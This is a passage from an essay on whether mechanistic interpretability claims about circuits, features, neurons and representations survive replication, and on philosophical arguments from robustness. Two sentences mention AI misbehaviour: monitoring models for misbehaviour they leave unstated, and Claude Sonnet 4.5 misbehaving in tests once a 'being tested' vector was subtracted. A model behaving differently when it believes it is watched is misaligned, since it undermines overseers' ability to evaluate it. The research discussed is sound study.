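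The team used about 335,000 interventions to establish the 220 claims, but about 8 million to find and compare candidate sets. A fresh test is still worthwhile because the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. In the GPT-2 models, the team simulated a researcher who tries every candidate on the same 100 prompts and reports whether any passes. When the best set was really half a percentage point below the threshold, this researcher wrongly claimed success 38% of the time. Even with 2,000 prompts, the figure was 16%.

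There is more reason to believe that a particular set of heads is enough to produce a behavior than that it is the only set that does. The weaker claim needs less evidence, and it would still be true if another team found a different set that works, whereas the claim of uniqueness would be false.

The weaker claim needs a limit on the number of heads. The last word is the same in both prompts, so if an experimenter swaps the outputs of all the heads at that word, the model always gives the second prompt's answer. Without a limit, the claim would only be that some set of heads carries the answer, which is true of any such model that does the task and is as empty as the structural claims Newman objected to. It is a real discovery that three heads out of 144 are enough.

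### The verdicts on edges, heads, size and function

The first and fourth claims below are assumptions behind talk of "the" circuit for a task, while the others come from particular explanations.

| Claim | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only these connections (edges) can do the task | Implementation | Dropped: other sets work about as well |
| In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads carry information about which name to avoid | Implementation | Kept |
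| The indirect-object circuit has more than two dozen heads | Implementation | No verdict: the later count of three heads answers a different question |
| Equally accurate models need the same number of heads | Implementation | Dropped |
| GPT-2 small finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one | Causal structure | Kept for prompts that repeat one name, which is what it was about |
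| To copy a sequence, a model finds where the current word appeared before and repeats what came next | Causal structure | Kept for both rare and common words |

The last claim comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022), who called the heads that do this "induction heads". In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads that attend to the right word in this way belonged to the core found in all five conditions. So for copying, as for the indirect-object task, heads with a recognisable function were much more stable than the connections between them.

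Some of that stability may come from easier tests. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those that the search rejected. When the Pythia team tested the strict core of the largest model this way, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. A list of heads can therefore seem complete even when most of the connections between them are missing.

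The claims about causal structure held up better here than in group multiplication, but they were also less likely to fail. They add little to a description of the behaviour, and a search that keeps only circuits with the right outputs will tend to find circuits that seem to do the same thing. The experiment with two rules partly addresses this concern by showing that circuits from the same search can fail to work on each other's inputs.

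The results for connections also raise a difficulty for selective realism. For most connections, another circuit can predict the model's accuracy without that connection, so the deletion procedure gives us little reason to believe that any one of them is essential. But if we stop believing in all of them at once, we are left with the strict core, which hardly works in the largest model. The evidence supports a claim about these connections as a group, which is that the model needs enough of them but no particular selection is the right one.

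## Features and their labels: whether the units of representation last

Even a complete list of the heads in a circuit would leave open what information passes between them. Researchers fill that gap with representational claims, and most such claims are really three claims in one. Suppose someone reports that a direction in a language model stands for "the subject is plural". They are claiming that:

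- the model holds information about whether the subject is plural, and uses it;
- this information comes in a unit of its own, here a direction;
- the label is right, and the unit does stand for a plural subject.

The best-known example of a wrong label comes from a network that plays a board game.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on the moves of about 20 million randomly generated games. They gave it only the names of squares, without the rules or a board. Its top prediction for the next move was still legal about 99.99% of the time.

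To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, were wrong about 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time. The team then altered the activations until the probe's prediction for one square changed. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

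Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same method with different labels. Their probes distinguished the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes classified about 99% of squares correctly in the later layers, and the team could change the model's predicted moves just by adding a direction to its activations.

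Some algebra explains the difference. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" if *m* = *ct* is +1. Because *t*² = 1, we also have *c* = *mt*, so a network that stores *m* and *t* has enough information to determine the colour. Working it out takes a multiplication, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe can't. Li and colleagues' better probes were probably doing the multiplication themselves. It also makes sense for a network to use "mine" and "yours", because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

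| Claim by Li and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model represents the board and uses this to predict moves | Kept |
| One can recover the colour of each disc from the activations | Kept |
| The model represents discs as black or white | Dropped: it represents them as mine or yours |
| The representation isn't linear | Dropped: it is linear under the new labels |

Later work raises some doubt about the first row. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) found that the model works out the board from many separate rules about small groups of squares. The model could still be representing the board, but this makes it sound less impressive. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a harder problem. They trained an Othello model a little further so that it would output the whole board, and some of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the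 same legal moves as the right ones. So a model may represent most of the board and still rely mainly on which moves are legal when it learns something new.

### From neurons to dictionaries

Researchers knew what to look for in the Othello model because a board has 64 squares, each with three possible states. Nobody has a similar list of what a language model represents, so researchers need a way to find the units before they can label them.

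Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons, the obvious candidate for the unit of representation, are not a natural unit for human understanding because so many of them respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps a little with others.

Two neurons can hold three features this way. Each feature gets a direction in a plane, 120° from the other two, and its reading is the dot product of that direction with the activations. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If the first two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both still show up, though more weakly. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if few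 features are active at once.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about them. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°, both neurons are polysemantic even though there are as many neurons as features.

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. For a list of activations **h**, the autoencoder calculates

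**z** = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>) and **ĥ** = W<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>.

The first step, the encoder, gives each feature in the dictionary a strength. The function σ makes most of these strengths zero, in some designs by keeping only the *k* largest. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W<sub>dec</sub>, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

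‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α · R(**z**),

where R is a penalty for using too many features. (Designs that keep only the *k* largest strengths can do without it.) A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 activations into 16,384 possible features, of which 64 are active at a time.

There are far too many features to label by hand, so researchers usually show a language model passages on which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. They score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where else the feature is active.

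### Training the same autoencoder twice

If autoencoders find the network's own units, two trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair features across the two autoencoders so that average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder.

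Only 42% of the 32,768 features met this standard, even though it is lenient enough to allow an angle of about 45°. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries and for an older design that penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features.

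Some of the features that appeared only once were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder was active on fragments of longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

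Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionary was smaller. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

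The stable features mattered far more to the model. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. A selective realist would hope for this pattern, because the features that the autoencoder's success depended on are the ones that recur.

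Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together span much the same region of the activation space in every run. In a three-dimensional region, for example, a direction that lies equally between three perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. It would count as a new feature, although the original three already span the region. In a synthetic test where the team knew the true features, autoencoders recovered a region of this kind but not the individual features in it. So instability doesn't show that a network has no units, because the network may have units that this method can't find.

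The result about regions is weaker than it sounds because the unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, by the team's measure, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to distinguish unstable features from the rest by their directions alone provides better evidence. It worked almost as well on an autoencoder with a different seed as on the one it had learned from.

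### Scores that random features can match

Autoencoders could agree with one another and still be wrong about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

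For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, the team made training harder instead. In some autoencoders the feature directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In others they could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting value was at least 0.8. These restricted versions did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary training | Restricted training |
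|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted autoencoders weren't entirely random, because their unrestricted parts could still learn. With tens of thousands of directions, some are bound to be useful. But the scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. The 0.8 limit also casts doubt on some comparisons between dictionaries. A feature at that limit would still count, by the 0.7 standard, as having the same direction as the random one it started from, so two autoencoders with the same seed could agree just because they started in the same place. Paulo and Belrose mention one study of features in neighbouring layers that used the same seed for all its autoencoders.

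High scores don't even require a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for the trained models. As with the randomised BERT, a likely reason is that the text already contains some of the structure.

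However, Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one token or a few. A label such as "the word 'awful'" could therefore be accurate in a random model, but an accurate label such as "disappointment" would be harder to explain without learning.

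Even in a trained model, a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's earlier work, including steering, which means strengthening a feature to change what the model writes. But steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction affects the output in that setting, which is not enough to support a label meant to apply in every setting.

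### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a circuit takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, which removed one of the main reasons for preferring features. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons were understandable all along.

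The essay starts with a famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped to present it as a mixture of unrelated things, but now thinks that it detects a V shape. This label is more specific than it might seem, since the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a later revision to the essay, which makes clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. Earlier work described the neuron's responses correctly but was wrong to claim that cats and cars have nothing in common.

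A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point with an imaginary neuron that is more active when a system is warmer and when two gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the audit treated these two "poles" separately. It found that about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

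*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the model and the standard are both different. The closest to a fair comparison is a new look at GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, where Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how much one counts as "one thing" and whether one includes weak activations.

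The companion paper reports tests that depend less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a description of each neuron in a sample from another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because even a rough idea of the topic would help. More impressively, the descriptions led to new passages on which neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

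*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons do to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running list of numbers for a token. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in answers about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of one of the Gospels. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron looks like an odd mixture when labelled by its inputs, but has one simple function when labelled by its output.

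Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and in most of those layers the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

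Neurons have one clear advantage over autoencoder features in that the network's own arithmetic singles them out. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we rotate the inputs by 45°, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get 1 and −1 instead. Rotating the axes changes the calculation, so the choice of axes isn't just a matter of description. Neurons also don't depend on the seed of a second network, as autoencoder features do.

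But this makes neurons real parts, which nobody disputed, without making them the only units of meaning. The Othello model's "mine" direction still exists and affects its moves, even if every neuron that contributes to it has one main job. The 2026 work undermines the claim that researchers must find features before they can understand anything, but it does much less to undermine the claim that some directions represent things. Nanda also worries, in the Hindustan Times, that understanding what a neuron mostly does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron might do something quite different in a rare combination with others.

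### Whether there is a complete list

Both the search for features and the return to neurons suggest that a long enough list of labeled units would describe the whole network. Lewis Smith questions this in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The hypothesis is that the basic variables of a network's computation are directions and that each stands for a concept people can understand. Smith argues that the first claim could be true without the second, since many of the basic variables might well match no human concept.

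A system can also behave according to a principle that no part of it represents. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that a rival designer criticized because it "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program stood for that idea, so even a complete list of its variables would not include it. The tendency came from all the program's rules working together.

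There is also evidence that some units need more than one dimension. In modular addition, for instance, each circle takes up two directions, and neither represents the number by itself. In the discussion of the post, one participant cites similar findings in language models as evidence against the hypothesis that features are independent single directions. The participant also considers it a merit of the hypothesis that it is strong enough to be refuted.

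The best reply drops the claim that each feature is a single direction but keeps the claim that representations are linear. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, what matters is whether representations add and scale as vectors do. If some features have several dimensions, most methods can adapt with little change. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that regions can be more stable than the features in them. However, the reply answers only the objection about dimensions. It gives no reason to expect that every region has a meaning people would recognise, or that tendencies like the chess program's will appear in any of them.

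Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to list every feature. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety soon, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words. The reasons for the shift are mostly practical, so it isn't evidence that a complete list is impossible.

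### Neighbours in different models

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah expresses his early view that the same features, and even the same circuits, form in networks with different designs and training data. This would be surprising if units are hard to pin down even in one network. Olah was talking mainly about vision models. For language, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Neurons therefore depend on the seed of the model, though not on the seed of an autoencoder.

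Relations between representations might recur even if the units don't. Two models could both place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "lorry" without having a single neuron in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that models come to agree on such relations as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. They gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item *i*, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in each model, A<sub>k</sub>(*i*) and B<sub>k</sub>(*i*), and calculated the average overlap:

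(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |A<sub>k</sub>(*i*) ∩ B<sub>k</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. In a set of 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the agreement is small but above chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many such comparisons can give wider and deeper models higher similarity scores simply because of their size. They corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model to remove any true correspondence, then checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations vanished. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, but not about how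 far apart they are.

This gives structural realism some support, since a relation survived and the units mostly didn't recur. But the relation is much looser than Fresnel's formulas, and it is a different kind of structure from the steps of a computation. None of these measures involves intervening on either model, so they can't show whether two models that sort the same photographs into the same neighbourhoods also use those neighbourhoods in the same way.

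## Whether recurring across explanations is a reason to believe

Some relations between representations recurred across separately trained models, but most units did not. One possible response is to believe whatever recurs and suspend judgement about the rest. For rival explanations of a single network, this would mean accepting only the claims they share.

Part of the policy's safety is a matter of logic. Suppose that two explanations, E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, can't both be true, and that both imply a claim S. S is true whenever either of them is, so

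P(S) ≥ P(E<sub>1</sub>) + P(E<sub>2</sub>).

If we give one explanation a probability of 40% and the other 30%, we have to give S at least 70%. S is more probable because it is a weaker claim, not because of any experiment, and the claims with the least content are the most probable. For example, every explanation of how a model picks the right name implies that it picks the right name, but that is the behaviour we needed to explain.

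Ayonrinde and Jaburi define precision, which can measure what we lose, as the average log probability of the data, assuming the explanation is true. Suppose an experiment has four possible results. An explanation that allows only one of them has a precision of log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. If two rivals predict different results and their shared part leaves both equally likely, the shared part scores −1 bit. A claim that predicts nothing about the experiment leaves all four results equally likely and scores −2 bits.

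By this standard, the shared part of the Clock and the Pizza is useful. Both algorithms turn numbers into angles and pick the answer on which several frequencies agree. Knowing this is enough to predict that removing those frequencies will ruin the network's performance, but not whether the network will do badly on inputs like (0, 29).

The connections shared by several circuits can be much less useful than a full circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the connections found under all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The logical guarantee covers only what the explanations jointly imply, and no explanation implies that the shared connections can do the task, only that its own circuit's connections can.

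### The intersection of independent lies

We need an argument from robustness to show that agreement is evidence, because logic alone can't show it. Robustness is the idea that a result deserves more trust if people reach it in several different ways.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently and trusting the results they have in common, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Biologists have to work with models they know are false, because they have to simplify, and they can't always tell whether a result depends on the biology or on the simplifications.

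One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Three models give this result. The first has only two kinds of environment, the second has a continuous range of them, and the third adds a gene with two variants.

A contrasting example is the claim that species with a high rate of increase, *r*, have smaller populations on average. This follows from a standard equation for a population *x* that grows towards a limit K:

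d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(K − *x*)/K.

But if predators also remove a fixed share of the population, this adds −*px* to the right-hand side. The population then settles at K(1 − *p*/*r*), which is larger when *r* is larger. The original result depended on leaving the predators out.

Levins also noticed that changeable weather, patchy habitats and scarce food can all make an environment uncertain, and all can broaden the range of conditions a species lives in. Someone who knows only that the environment is uncertain can predict the broader range but can't tell what made the environment uncertain. Similarly, someone who knows only what the Clock and the Pizza share can't tell which one a network uses.

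Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurements and experiments and used reliability theory to explain why it should work. If every step in an argument has a 10% chance of error, a ten-step argument is free of errors only 35% of the time. But if a conclusion has three separate arguments for it, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%.

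This calculation assumes that the arguments fail independently. Wimsatt's main example of that assumption failing is group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms instead of between individuals. The biologist Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, almost all of which implied that it rarely matters. Yet when he bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection. He then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification, not prejudice.

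Experiments can share a mistake too. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes the mesosome, a structure biologists thought they had found inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers saw it in several species with both light and electron microscopes, and some purified it and tested its chemistry. Most scientists now think it was an artefact of how researchers prepared the samples.

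However, a shared weakness doesn't make a conclusion false. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics pointed out that all six depended on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein. They were right that the evidence wasn't independent, but the substance was DNA.

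Mechanistic interpretability has many such bottlenecks. Two teams may use the same prompts, the same replacement values for ablation, or the same language model to label their features. The results from untrained networks suggest that the text itself is another bottleneck. If several methods pick up a pattern that is already in the text, their results can agree even when the network has learned nothing.

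### Agreement among models and among experiments

Orzack and Sober (1993) rejected Levins's argument in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". According to *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Orzack and Sober also claimed that robustness analysis is a nonempirical form of confirmation, effective only in unusual circumstances.

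If we knew that one of several models was true, we could safely believe whatever they all imply. But Levins's models were all false, and nobody had observed anything new when the third model gave the same result as the first two.

Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* offers a more modest defence. In one of its examples, a model of predators and prey, a poison that kills both in proportion to their numbers leaves more prey and fewer predators. The original model assumed that the prey can't hide. Later modellers got the same result for prey that can, which showed that the assumption didn't matter. This makes it reasonable to become more confident that the result comes from what the models share, namely that the predators live off the prey.

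Lehtinen reports that McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the objection in 2025, arguing that what a model implies is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing by deriving the same result again. Lehtinen replies that real scientists aren't perfect reasoners and don't know in advance everything their models imply. The reply seems right, but it supports only a belief about which parts of the models produce the result. Lehtinen accepts that evidence from the world is still needed to show that the result is true, and that the extra support may never be very strong.

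Experimental results, unlike those of models, are already evidence about the world. Dethier argues that agreement among models can provide confirmation in the same way as agreement among experiments, but Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, gives a reason for doubt. If several models of an epidemic all predict that a measure will stop the disease, the fact that it would can explain their agreement only if we also assume that the models are good enough to detect whether it would.

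Agreement about a neural network can be between experiments or between models. Two experiments on the network, such as a probe and an interchange intervention, might both indicate that one direction stands for "the subject is plural". If the agreement is only between two idealised algorithms that both imply there should be such a direction, the network might work in some third way.

### How much a second method adds

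Suppose the odds are even that a claim about a network is true. Two methods each report the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. To find the new odds, multiply the old odds by

P(both report it | it is true) / P(both report it | it is false).

One report would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. The effect of two reports depends on how the methods' errors are related:

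| How the two methods behave | The odds are multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 9 | 90% |
| Half the time, the second method just repeats the first | 4.4 | 81% |
| Their errors always coincide | 3 | 75% |
| Their errors are independent, but each reports a false claim 80% of the time | 1.27 | 56% |

If two methods' errors always coincide, the second report adds no evidence. Methods that report almost everything, whether or not it is true, provide very little evidence even when their errors are independent. It would take 19 such reports to reach 90%.

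Stegenga and Menon emphasise that we can multiply the odds like this only if the reports are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Using different equipment or different theories doesn't guarantee that. In one of their examples, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of whom are from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower it to 33%. They admit that the example is contrived, but the hair and blood tests have nothing in common from which the detective could have told that the clues weren't independent.

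Interpretability researchers could measure such figures, which historians can only guess at. They could run both methods on 100 networks in which a claim is known to be false. If each method reports the claim for 30 of them and the methods' errors are independent, both should report it for about nine networks. If both report it for the same 30, the second method adds no support to the first.

Networks with random weights are the easiest to make, but Méloux and colleagues consider it a very low bar to do better on a trained network than on a random one. Networks that do the same task by a different, known mechanism would be a more informative comparison.

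Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives an account of robustness that doesn't require independence. As Harris explains it, a new method provides support if its result rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. One suggestion was that a sexual drive in the pollen moved the grains, but this became implausible when inorganic particles turned out to move the same way. That left fewer rivals to Albert Einstein's later explanation, that molecules in the water were hitting the grains. Seeing the motion in another kind of pollen would have added much less support.

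This is useful advice for choosing a second method. Suppose a probe can predict from a network's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. One rival explanation is that the information was already in the words, which researchers can test by running the probe on an untrained network. Another is that the network contains the information but doesn't use it, which they can test with an intervention. A second probe of a slightly different design would rule out neither.

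### When every current explanation is wrong

Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives applies to the shared part too. If S is what the current rivals share, then

P(S) = P(one of them is true) + P(none of them is true) × P(S, if none of them is true).

Suppose the current explanations all imply S, but we give them a combined probability of only 20%, and give S a 25% chance of being true if they are all false. The probability of S is then 20% + 80% × 25% = 40%. The fact that the explanations share S is reassuring only if one of them is probably true or there is some other reason to believe S.

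For example, Chughtai and colleagues thought that networks trained on shuffles of five cards score answers by a trace, while Stander and colleagues thought that they count shared cosets. For the main representation in those networks, both accounts imply that all wrong answers that misplace two cards get the same score. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues later found, those scores can differ depending on which two cards are misplaced, though a network that contains several such circuits might even out some of the differences. Anyone who had committed to the prediction would have been wrong, even though two opposing accounts implied it.

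Modular addition is a milder case. The Clock and the Pizza both place the input to a layer of neurons on a flat plane for each frequency, but the torus, a third possibility that nobody had considered, does not. The two explanations' more general claim about angles and frequencies still held.

A claim can avoid this problem if it has support that doesn't depend on any of the rival explanations. For example, anyone with a network's weights can check whether a neuron uses a single irrep, and the result would hold even if every proposed algorithm turned out to be wrong.

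### What the policy would throw away

Sometimes only one method can detect something real. Wimsatt gives an example from satellite pictures of Mars. Scientists combined many images to average out random noise, but the moon Deimos was in a different place in each image, so the procedure removed it too. They knew Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program to recover it. Researchers who average over thousands of prompts could likewise miss a mechanism that a language model uses for only a few kinds of sentence.

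The policy also lets a careless explanation rule out a claim that a careful one includes, simply by omitting it. Adding explanations can only shrink the set of shared claims, so researchers would have to decide which rivals are good enough to count. That requires some other way to judge explanations, which the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

If the policy were softened to allow any claim that no rival contradicts, the logical guarantee wouldn't cover the added claims, because a rival that doesn't address a claim doesn't support it.

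Explanations can also differ because the networks themselves differ. The 30 small networks that learned to tell odd from even needed from two to four neurons to carry the answer. If a separate team had studied each network, they would have reported different numbers and all been right. The only claim true of all 30 is that four neurons are enough, which is less than anyone could learn by studying one of them. The policy therefore makes sense only for rival explanations of the same network.

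Finally, people who work on a particular model often need to identify specific parts of it. Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in tests by subtracting one vector from its activations. They couldn't have identified that vector from only the shared claim that some part of the model represents being tested.

Disagreements between explanations can be more useful than agreements for choosing the next experiment. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that finding a result fragile can be as valuable as finding it robust, or more so. Zhong and colleagues learned most from inputs on which the Clock and the Pizza disagree. But researchers can investigate a claim without believing it, so this objection applies only to someone who ignores whatever the rival explanations don't share.

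### Four policies, and how a paper would differ

There are at least three alternatives to the policy. Researchers could commit to whatever has passed a severe test, commit to each claim by degree, or commit only relative to a purpose. Suppose that two teams agree about the causal structure of the invented model that continues "The letters in the drawer" with "are". One team thinks that head 3 in layer 5 copies the subject's number, while the other gives this job to head 1 in layer 6. The first team's paper would depend on its policy:

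| The team commits | What its paper would say |
|---|---|
| To what the rivals share | "Both explanations imply that the subject's number reaches the last word. We take no position on which head carries it." |
| To what passed a severe test | "Swapping head 3's output changed the verb in 94% of new sentences. In control networks where another head does the copying, the same swap changed it in 2%." |
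| By degree | "We give 75% to head 3, 15% to head 1 in layer 6, and 10% to something nobody has proposed." |
| Relative to a purpose | "Head 3's output is good enough for predicting the verb in present-tense sentences. We haven't tested whether changing it is a safe way to edit the model." |

A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it, an idea that the philosopher Deborah Mayo developed in detail. Researchers who believe claims that pass severe tests can believe a detail that only one team has found. They also have to report how often the test succeeds when the claim is false, because a success rate of 94% means little without that figure. Compact proofs are severe in one respect, since a bad explanation can't produce a false guarantee of accuracy.

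But passing a severe test isn't always enough. If very few of the candidates are true, most of the claims that pass can be false, as with the 1,000 candidate circuits in the example of the base rate fallacy. So a paper should also mention how many candidates the researchers tried.

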